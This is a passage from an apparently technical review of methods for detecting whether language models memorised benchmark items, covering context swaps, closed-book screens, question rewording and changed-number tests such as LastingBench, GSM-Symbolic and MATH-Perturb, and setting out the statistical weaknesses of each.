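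So the models had memorised many of the answers and withheld them when told to. Swapping the context under the strict prompt mostly measures whether the models follow that instruction. Under the permissive prompt, the swap shows that they can fall back on memory, but not whether they use it when the context contains the right facts.

### Irrelevant text can block recall

Sometimes a model fails to use what it knows even when the prompt asks it to. Because of this suppression effect, mentioned earlier, showing that a model could have answered from memory does not establish that it did.

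Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, asked each model about a set of facts, kept only those it answered correctly, and asked about them again with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. The questions were multiple choice with an "unknown" option, and the instructions told the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1-70B 55% and Qwen2-7B 81%.

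The knowledge hadn't gone anywhere. When the instructions made the model state what it knew before answering, GPT-4o's "unknown" rate fell to 0.5%.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied how irrelevant text lowers accuracy in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They placed irrelevant sentences before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" lowered the internal score for "Berlin", although the model's stored associations with Germany were essentially unchanged. Part of the drop came from a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. These heads shifted some of their attention to the added sentence and passed on less support for the answer from the question. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of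 the accuracy lost to distracting material, averaged over four tasks. In these models, at least, irrelevant text interferes with recall without erasing the stored knowledge.

Stronger models may be affected less. In Cheng and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, chose "unknown" only 6% of the time. In Canedo's test, the average F1 was 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with the wrong facts. This drop is small, and differences between the two prompts could explain some of it. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong facts than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

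These experiments show that the model and the prompt strongly affect how often a document keeps a model from using what it learned in training. None of them reproduces the normal benchmark condition, where the document contains the answer.

Suppression also makes the context swap harder to interpret. A model that gives no answer when the original paragraphs are replaced with ones about rock bands has changed its response, so the test counts it as using the context. It may still have recalled "pygmy chimpanzee" from memory in the original run, when paragraphs about reserves and apes made the question look answerable.

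### Right answers that need neither the document nor a stored answer

Suppose that a model really did ignore the document. It still doesn't follow that it remembered the answer, particularly in multiple choice.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed even the question. They tested four open models on ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), giving them only the answer options and a few worked examples of the format. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

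Leaked test items could have explained this, so Balepur and colleagues tested for them. They gave the models each question and asked for the letter of the right option, but left the options blank, removed them or replaced all four with the right answer. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This result rules out little more than exact memorisation, since a model that had learned the answer's text but not its letter would also fail.

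Some of the success probably came from artifacts. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could use style to pick the right answer. But models could also infer the missing question from the options. When Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 guess the question and then answer its own guess, it often chose the right option. They examined 43 ARC cases where the model chose correctly and its guessed question made sense, and in 42% of them the guess meant the same as the original question.

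Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that models that reason before answering can also succeed when given only the answer options. The models' written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question. The paper disputes the view that success on partial input is always a flaw.

The benchmarks Balepur and colleagues used have no documents, but their finding also applies to benchmarks that do. Removing the document from a multiple-choice item still leaves the question and the options, while their models had only the options. GPT-4o's above-chance score on LongBench v2 without the texts could therefore come from memory or from options that were easy to narrow down, and correcting for chance doesn't separate the two. Free-form questions have no options to exploit, so a correct answer without the text is more likely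 to come from memory, although the model could still have reasoned from general knowledge.

### When the model fails without the context

Researchers also make the reverse inference and treat an item as clean if the model can't answer it without the context. For example, in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) screened chemistry questions by running models without context, and treated the questions the models failed as requiring retrieval.

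Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show what such a screen can miss. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. The premise got A, C or E, the hypothesis got B, D or F, and the two together gave away the label:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
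| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column contains every label once. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot use the word B to predict the label, because B appears with all three labels. The same is true of the code words in the premise for a model that sees only the premise. A model that sees both words can always look up the correct label without understanding either sentence, and no partial-input test can detect this shortcut.

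Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". The word doesn't show whether the boy is crying, but people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and the model correctly chose contradiction.

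A document can prompt a model to recall an answer it has memorised. A model that doesn't recognise the Lomako reserve's French name fails the question closed-book, but once the document mentions bonobos, it can recall the old name without being told it. The closed-book screen has passed the item as clean, even though the answer came from memory. Cheng and colleagues deliberately built questions that work this way. One asks for the shape of the planet that "Z-man" was born on. The only relevant fact on the page is that Z-man was born on Earth, so the model needs both the page and its own knowledge of Earth's shape to answer.

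Leaked items could behave similarly. If the training data contained the ten paragraphs followed by the question and answer, the paragraphs are part of what the model memorised. By Nwadike and colleagues' definition, memorisation typically works only while the prompt stays close to the original, so removing the paragraphs could be enough to make recall fail. The closed-book test would then miss the items that leaked most completely.

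The instructions can also cause a low closed-book score. Without any facts, Canedo's models scored 0.299 when asked to answer as best they could, but 0.035 when instructed to use only the provided facts. A tester who left in the second instruction would have concluded that the models could answer almost none of the questions without the context.

Asking a model for the answer outright is also a demanding test of knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produce certain facts, such as a book's author, still rate the right name as more likely than a random wrong one. The evidence is thin, because the paper stresses that accuracy never falls below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But a model could plausibly hold a fact too weakly to produce it and still recognise it when it appears in the text. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of how models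 choose between conflicting documents, the model gave no sign of knowing the answer on 1,131 of 1,386 items in a closed-book check. The paper sensibly calls this check "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

### How many correct answers were also available without the document

Even with these problems, closed-book accuracy puts limits on how much of a score memory could explain. Let a be accuracy with the document, b accuracy without it and o the overlap, meaning the share of items that the model gets right both ways. The overlap can't be larger than either accuracy. It also can't be smaller than a + b − 1, because two groups that add up to more than 100% of the items must share some:

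max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ o ≤ min(a, b)

For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a is 0.69 and b is 0.41, so o lies between 0.10 and 0.41. The table shows what each extreme would mean, as well as the case where answering correctly without the document is independent of answering correctly with it.

| Share of all items | Smallest overlap | No relationship | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
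| Right only with the document | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Right only without it | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Wrong both ways | 0 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| **Share of correct answers also available closed-book** | **14%** | **41%** | **59%** |

GPT-4o could therefore also give somewhere between about 14% and 59% of its correct answers without the context. The two scores aren't enough to narrow this range, but comparing the two runs item by item would give the exact figure without running the model again.

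The true figure is probably near the top of the range. For it to be at the bottom, adding the document would have to turn about three quarters of GPT-4o's correct answers into wrong ones. Astaraki and colleagues measured this kind of loss for eleven models on their chemistry questions. On average, only 6.7% of the answers that were right without context became wrong when the model could search for evidence over several rounds, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. If the two runs had been unrelated, the average would have been around 19%, the models' average error rate with search.

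If GPT-4o lost 6.7% of its closed-book answers on HotpotQA, the overlap would be 0.38, or 55% of its correct answers. This is only a rough guide, because the models in the chemistry study did better when they did their own searching than when they were given the correct paragraphs up front (82% against 56% for GPT-4o). The loss with a fixed document could well be larger.

Knowing the exact overlap still wouldn't reveal where the answers came from. Three models could all have the largest possible overlap, 0.41, and differ in how many of their correct answers come from memory. The first always reads the document and happens to succeed on every question it could have answered without it, perhaps because familiar topics are easier to read about. None of its correct answers come from memory. The second recalls the answer whenever it can and reads only when it can't, so 59% of its correct answers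 come from memory. The third is the cartoon model from earlier, which ignores the document on about half of the items whether or not it has memorised the answer, and 31% of its correct answers come from memory.

All three score 0.69 with the document and 0.41 without it, and they can get exactly the same items right and wrong. To tell them apart, a tester needs an altered item on which reading and remembering lead to different answers.

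## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

One way to alter an item is to reword the question and keep the document and answer the same. The Lomako question could become "The Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects the home of an animal that people used to call what?" A model that reads the ten paragraphs should answer this about as well as the original, but one that memorised HotpotQA's question with its answer might not recognise the new wording and might fail.

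Fang and colleagues write the reworded question as q̃ and treat an item as leaked when the model answers the original correctly, L(q, C) = a*, but the reworded version incorrectly, L(q̃, C) ≠ a*. Their pseudocode is looser and flags any item the model gets wrong after rewording, even if it also got the original wrong, so a question that is too hard for the model counts as memorised.

Most research on rewording uses benchmarks that don't give the model a document to read, such as MMLU and ARC. The model has to answer these questions from its weights or by reasoning, so the test can only distinguish memory of a specific question from more general knowledge. Making and checking the rewordings involves the same problems as in benchmarks with documents.

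### How researchers make and check rewordings

Researchers usually have a language model write the rewordings, because benchmarks contain thousands of questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked the rewordings more carefully than most. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, either following a tip such as reordering the clauses or using a tone such as casual or polite. The researchers discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for the same thing, and a separate natural language inference (NLI) model checked that each entailed the other. Finally, human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the pairs.

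The annotators accepted 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The rejected 2% to 8% matter because the changes in accuracy are also only a few points. The table compares the rejected share with the average change in accuracy over 13 models, from the original wording to all wordings.

| Benchmark | Rewordings that annotators rejected | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
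| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.6% | −5.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 5.4% | −2.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.1% | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.0% | −0.6 |

Accuracy fell most on the benchmarks with the highest share of faulty rewordings. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, roughly the drop that faulty questions would cause in any model, whether or not it had memorised answers. Four benchmarks are too few to be confident in this pattern, and most models scored under 10% on SimpleQA, so their accuracy could not fall much. But a drop of about 5 points is weak evidence of memorisation unless the tester knows that far fewer than 5% of the rewordings are faulty.

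Other studies do less to check that the rewording keeps the meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They told it to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". Both instructions could change a question's meaning, because some multiple-choice questions ask which option is not true, and others are unfinished sentences that the right option completes.

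As evidence that the rewordings were sound, they note that models gave more distinct answers to a question as more versions of it were added. The number of distinct answers can't fall when versions are added, so bad rewordings would have produced much the same result. They say that manual checks are still needed. Fang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, report no check of meaning.

### Falls and rises in LastingBench

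The table gives Fang and colleagues' scores in per cent before and after rewording, with the documents present both times. The change in percentage points is in brackets, and the models are ordered from the largest fall on 2WikiMQA to the largest rise.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 50 (−33) | 64 → 57 (−7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 → 58 (−25) | 64 → 52 (−12) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 67 (−5) | 71 → 62 (−9) |
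| GPT-4o | 72 → 72 (0) | 69 → 57 (−12) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 → 67 (0) | 68 → 62 (−6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 52 (+3) | 60 → 53 (−7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 → 65 (+4) | 65 → 62 (−3) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 70 (+10) | 60 → 63 (+3) |
| Phi-4 | 63 → 80 (+17) | 57 → 62 (+5) |

Fang and colleagues discuss the drops in score, especially Qwen3-8B's, and conclude that newer and larger models have memorised more. But if the two Qwen3 models are excluded, the average score on 2WikiMQA rose by 4 points.

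Some of this movement could be chance. The questions come from an earlier collection, for which Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) took 200 from each dataset (*LongBench*). Let b be the number of questions that a model gets right only in the original wording, and c the number it gets right only after rewording. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If gains and losses were equally likely, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Fang and colleagues report only the net change, b − c, which is enough to calculate how many answers would have to flip for chance to be a reasonable explanation. A 3-point change is 6 questions out of 200, so χ² exceeds 3.84 only if fewer than 10 answers flipped in total. For a 7-point change, the maximum is 51 flipped answers. For a 12-point change, such as GPT-4o's on HotpotQA, it is 150, and it is very unlikely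 that more than 150 answers flipped.

So chance could explain many of the small changes, but not Qwen3-8B's fall of 33 points or Phi-4's rise of 17.

Memorising the original question can't explain why a score rises after rewording. The rewording might have made the questions easier, which is plausible for 2WikiMQA because its questions come from templates and can be stilted. But if rewording can affect difficulty that much, a score could also fall because the questions got harder, and GPT-4o's score could have stayed the same because clearer wording made up for a loss of memorised answers.

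Grading is another possible explanation. Of the nine models, only Phi-4 and Claude 3 Haiku had scores that rose by more than a trivial amount on both datasets. They also have by far the largest gaps between "exact match" and F1, which, as explained earlier, suggests wordy replies and a lenient grader. If the new wording led to longer replies, the grader would have found the reference answer more often. The F1 scores after rewording would help to settle this, but Fang and colleagues don't give them.

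Memorisation doesn't neatly explain Qwen3-8B's 33-point fall either. Without the documents, it answered 27% of the 2WikiMQA questions correctly, about the same as the older Qwen2.5-32B (28%), whose score rose after rewording. Losing all of those answers would have lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 27 points. It might have memorised some items in a form that it could recall only with the documents present, but a low score without them is not evidence of that.

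On HotpotQA, seven of the nine models scored lower after the rewording, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all nine answered the same rewordings. If the rewording had spoiled ten of the 200 questions, a perfect reader would have lost 5 points, close to the average fall of 5.3.

### Results on MMLU and ARC

Score changes on larger benchmarks are less likely to be due to chance. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) reworded all of MMLU, about 14,000 test questions, and applied McNemar's test to each model's results. With rewordings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22 of 27 open models did noticeably worse, and the average drop was 2.15%. The team checked every rewording automatically, audited about a fifth by hand, and corrected the 1–2% that had changed the meaning.

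The drops in accuracy are probably real, but their cause is less clear. Some of the changes inserted distractor phrases, which can make a question harder without changing its meaning. McNemar's test can only show that a model's accuracy differs between the original and reworded questions, but Cohen-Inger and colleagues label a model "overfit" whenever it does significantly better on the originals.

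Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, where 28 of their 34 models did worse on reworded questions, five stayed about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models barely changed. They also checked whether rewording lowered the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. The correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant. With only six benchmarks, all published between 2017 and 2020, they had little chance of detecting a relationship.

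Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to link falls in accuracy to leaks more directly. They took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write an ordinary rewording of each, plus a version that described the main person or thing in the question indirectly instead of naming it. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the rewordings and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

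Scores fell on the indirect versions by 19.8 points in both professional law and moral scenarios, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in US history. Separately, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained enough of its text and the right answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this standard. They argue that the subjects with the largest falls are also the most contaminated.

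The evidence for this match is poor. They deliberately searched for different questions from the ones they reworded, and none of the six reworded subjects is among the 15 they list as most contaminated. They use web traces for philosophy as evidence about moral scenarios, and web traces for professional accounting as evidence about law. With about 17 questions per subject, a fall of 19.8 points is a little over three questions. The size of the average fall is also uncertain, because it is 7.0 points in the results by model and 11.5 in the results by subject, which should come from the same answers. A much better test would be to search for the reworded questions themselves and check whether accuracy fell more on those with web traces.

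The indirect versions also differ in difficulty from the original questions. If the Lomako question mentioned only "a Congolese reserve dating from 1991", the model would first have to identify the reserve. On the ordinary rewordings, GPT-4o gained 8.9 points while four of the other five models scored lower. GPT-4o had written those rewordings, so their style may have suited it.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) avoided this last problem by having one model reword the questions and a model from a different family answer them. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each took both roles, on about 300 questions each from the easy and hard parts of ARC. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four combinations of model and difficulty.

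The automatic checks in that study required a rewording to differ from the original and to be at least 60% as long, but they didn't compare meanings. Navarro Carranza checked rewordings by hand and found that some had added or dropped information, which would exaggerate the falls in scores. When a rewording repeatedly failed the automatic checks, the study used the original question instead, which would make the falls look smaller.

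### Models that are sensitive to any wording

Even a perfect rewording can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Faghih and colleagues found that answers often changed, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original questions and when they scored each question by its most common result across the different wordings. Yet on 23% of the questions, that result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original one. They conclude that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination, since memorising the originals would not explain why a model succeeds on a rewording after failing on the original.

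When a second judge, GPT-5, also had to approve each GSM8K rewording, the share of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It stayed about the same for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 (12.7% to 12.8%). So faulty rewordings seem to cause a good part of the changed results in strong models, while weak models really are sensitive to wording.

This instability is a serious problem for labelling individual items as leaked. Suppose a model has never seen a benchmark and gets each question right in a random 80% of its possible wordings. It will score about 80% both before and after rewording. But it will get about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the items right in the original wording and wrong in the new one, and all of these would be labelled as leaked under Fang and colleagues' rule. About as many items will flip the other way. A tester who looks only at the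 questions the model first got right will find losses even when nothing has leaked, so losses suggest leakage only if they clearly outnumber the gains.

### Whether memorised content fails abruptly

A single rewording only allows a comparison of performance before and after it, so some researchers who study models that write code have changed the input in steps. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses what it calls the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which is that performance collapses after a small change when the model has memorised the content, but declines gradually when the model understands it. The paper illustrates this by having GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. As the researchers corrupted the texts more heavily, GPT-4o's performance dropped abruptly on the poem and gradually on the BBC text.

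They then tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in words, they made five rewordings and ordered them by distance from the original. For tasks that start from code, they renamed more and more of the variables. The model gave three answers at each level, and the score was the largest fall in average performance m between neighbouring levels:

sensitivity = max over j of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

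The clearest result was for StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems, where sensitivity reached about 0.8. Most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so this result seems to support the hypothesis. But Djiré and colleagues say the training data also included CodeContest, another set of programming problems, and StarCoder's sensitivity didn't stand out in the same way there.

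High and low sensitivity scores can both have other explanations. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be sensitive because it barely understands the problem and struggles when the wording changes. They found low sensitivity on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect of having leaked. They mostly take this as a sign of real learning, but also suggest that a model that saw an item very many times might learn to tolerate small changes to it.

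A model can also get a low sensitivity score by being bad at the task, because a model that is always wrong has no performance to lose. Lunardi and colleagues saw something similar among their smaller models, where the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent across rewordings. Because high and low scores can each have many causes, the sensitivity score is more useful for choosing which benchmarks to investigate than for deciding whether a model memorised one.

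### Memorised answers that survive rewording

The test also misses memorised answers, because a model may not need the exact wording of a question to recall its answer. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4 on three benchmarks, including MMLU. A model that was trained on several phrasings of the Lomako question, or on a translation of it, could probably recognise a new phrasing.

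An even bigger gap is that rewording can at best detect memory of the benchmark's own questions, not knowledge of the underlying facts. A model that knows the bonobo's former name can answer any clear version of the question from memory. GPT-4o's steady 72% on 2WikiMQA is therefore poor evidence that it was reading, especially since it could answer 35% of those questions without the documents.

### Rewording questions that the model cannot have seen

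A control would make the falls much easier to interpret. The tester writes new questions of the same kind, keeps them private, and rewords them with the same model and the same checks. The model can't have memorised the new questions, so any fall on them must come from faulty rewordings, added difficulty or general sensitivity to wording. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two falls:

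excess fall = (fall on published questions) − (fall on new questions)

If GPT-4o lost 12 points on HotpotQA and 10 on new questions, memorised wording would account for only about 2.

The new questions should preferably draw on the same Wikipedia articles as the old ones. If they were about recent events, the model would know neither the questions nor the facts. Knowing the facts probably makes a model less sensitive to wording, so rewording might lower its score more on the recent events for that reason alone, and the comparison would then understate the memorisation.

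The control needs a lot of questions. If a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong, a drop in accuracy measured on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such drops has a margin of about 9. Reducing the margin on the difference to 3 points would take roughly 1,700 questions in each set.

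## Changing the question so that the answer should change

A reworded question should get the same answer as the original. Researchers can also edit a question so that the original answer becomes wrong. A model that reads the edited question should change its answer, so repeating the original answer suggests the model may have memorised it.

The tester looks for one particular wrong answer because a model can fail a reworded question in many ways, most of them unrelated to memory, but would rarely answer "pygmy chimpanzee" by chance.

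| Edit | Original question (answer) | Edited question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different relation | What is the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako reserve protects? (pygmy chimpanzee) | What is the current name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako reserve protects? | Bonobo |
| Negation | Which of these two bands is from Norway? (the first) | Which of these two bands is not from Norway? | The second |
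| Different person | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (chief of protocol) | What government position did the actor who played Corliss Archer's father hold? | "I don't know", unless the text gives one |
| Changed number | A child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings. A tube of balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? (14) | The same, with 10 stuffed animals | 12 |

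If a model still answers 14 to the edited toy problem, it probably remembers the original, because correct arithmetic on the new numbers gives 12. The model's wrong answer to the edited Lomako question could instead have come from the paragraphs, which still contain "pygmy chimpanzee".

### LastingBench's contradictory questions

Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each question into a contradictory version, q_con, and left the documents unchanged. They treated an item as leaked when the model still gave the original answer, L(q_con, C) = a*. By design, the documents did not answer some of the edited questions, so models could reply "I don't know".

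The table shows how often each model still gave the original answer after the question was changed, on HotpotQA and on MultiFieldQA, whose questions each concern a single document. A model that seldom gave the reference answer to the original questions has few such answers to repeat, so the figures in brackets are each rate divided by the model's score on those questions.

| Model | HotpotQA | MultiFieldQA |
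|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% (67%) | 19% (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37% (57%) | 11% (31%) |
| Phi-4 | 34% (60%) | 14% (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% (48%) | 20% (49%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% (33%) | 7% (17%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% (30%) | 11% (28%) |
| GPT-4o | 18% (26%) | 2% (4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% (18%) | 7% (19%) |

The raw rates are much lower on MultiFieldQA, but for three of the eight models the difference nearly disappears in the bracketed figures.

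Fang and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised answers. If so, the models that know the most answers should return the old one most often, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA and the lowest rates of returning the old answer. Across the eight models, the correlation between closed-book score and this rate is −0.33, which is too weak to mean much with so few models but isn't the positive relationship that memorisation would predict. Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 are near the top of this table, which suggests heavy memorisation, but they were also the only two models whose scores clearly rose on both datasets after equivalent rewording, which suggests the opposite.

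The study's apparently lenient grading could explain part of this. A model that replies "Formerly the pygmy chimpanzee, it is now called the bonobo" has answered the edited Lomako question correctly, but the grader would count it as returning the old answer. This would inflate the rates of wordy models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4. But Qwen2.5-32B seems to give short replies, and it still returned the old answer 37% of the time, so grading is unlikely to explain the whole result.

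### A careless reader also gives the old answer

The bigger problem is that the prompt still includes the original document, which contains the old answer. Suppose a model fails to detect that "former" has become "current" in the edited Lomako question. It searches the document for an animal with two names, finds the bonobo paragraph and copies "pygmy chimpanzee". The test flags the answer as memorised, although the model took it from the document and would have copied a different name if the paragraph had contained one.

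The results in the table fit careless reading at least as well as they fit memorisation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best at answering the original HotpotQA questions, and models that read more accurately should miss fewer edits. This isn't decisive, because stronger models could also be better at detecting an edit and avoiding a memorised answer.

Like rewording, this test does not detect models that have learned the underlying facts, since a model that has learned about bonobos can answer the changed question correctly from memory.

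### Changed numbers in mathematics

Word problems mostly avoid the first difficulty. If 8 stuffed animals are changed to 10, the 8 no longer appears in the text, so a model can answer as though there were still 8 only if it remembers the original problem.

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), though the models it covers are now well out of date. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The toy problem above is a shortened version of their example. Of the 25 models tested, 22 scored lower on the 5,000 new problems than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names, which leaves the answer the same, had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues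 suggested that the original problems might have leaked into the training data, and argued more broadly that models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

The statistics don't support much of this. Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, one did better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. Pooling representative models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

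The critics also noticed that the new numbers could be larger than the originals. The total in the original toy problem is 62, but the template only allowed totals between 100 and 500. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. Arithmetic slips alone would therefore lower accuracy by 4.5 points on this one template, while the model's total fall across the benchmark was 5.9 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, but don't adopt those assumptions.

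*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 open models. Its analysis lets difficulty vary by template, which is more appropriate because the new problems are variants of the old ones. Eight models changed significantly. The numbers in the new problems were larger overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, its drop was also no longer significant, which suggests that the large numbers had caused it. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the paper found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. All the models had under 30 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about the largest ones.

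The main results in this dispute are accuracy scores, which don't distinguish one wrong answer from another. Counting how often a model gave the original problem's answer would have helped identify memorised answers, since an arithmetic slip would rarely produce that same number.

### Simple edits and hard edits

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) controlled the difficulty of the edits more carefully. Twelve PhD students made small changes to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, so that every answer changed. They wrote a simple version of each problem, which the original method can still solve, and a hard version, which needs a different method.

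| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The large drops in accuracy on the hard edits are poor evidence of memorisation, because the new problems are harder. A model that had never seen MATH would probably also do worse on them than on the originals.

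The simple edits are more informative, particularly because 164 of the problems come from MATH's training set, which developers are free to train on, and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems. If the edits had simply made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both sets, so this pattern is about as clear a sign of memorisation as these tests produce. o1-mini shows no such sign, since its score on the training problems hardly changed.

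Huang and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. In one problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the model must find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three are chosen in order, and the model must find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now be in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, its solution required only that the three people sit together, and it answered 1/12.

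Huang and colleagues call this memorisation, and from inspecting 20 errors they estimate that it caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But someone who had never seen the original problem could misread the new condition in the same way and calculate 1/12 from scratch. So careless reading could explain errors in mathematics too when the edit changes a condition in words. Huang and colleagues also found that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could hurt performance on the hard edits, because models missed the difference and followed the old solution. LastingBench's contradictory questions are similar in that the document contains the old answer.

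The scoring rule can also exaggerate a fall in scores. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, created up to five versions of each problem in a set of competition problems, and recommend giving credit only if a model solves every version. On problems from a 2023 competition, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B scored 73.9% on the originals and 57.0% under this rule, but it averaged 72.0% across the individual versions. Most of the fall came from requiring the model to solve every version. A model that solves each version 90% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 59% of the time.

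### Pairing an edit with a paraphrase

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, counted how often models gave the original answer after the question had been changed. They studied three versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. The models sometimes gave the right answer when the researchers left the reasoning blank. The models could have worked out these answers internally or remembered them.

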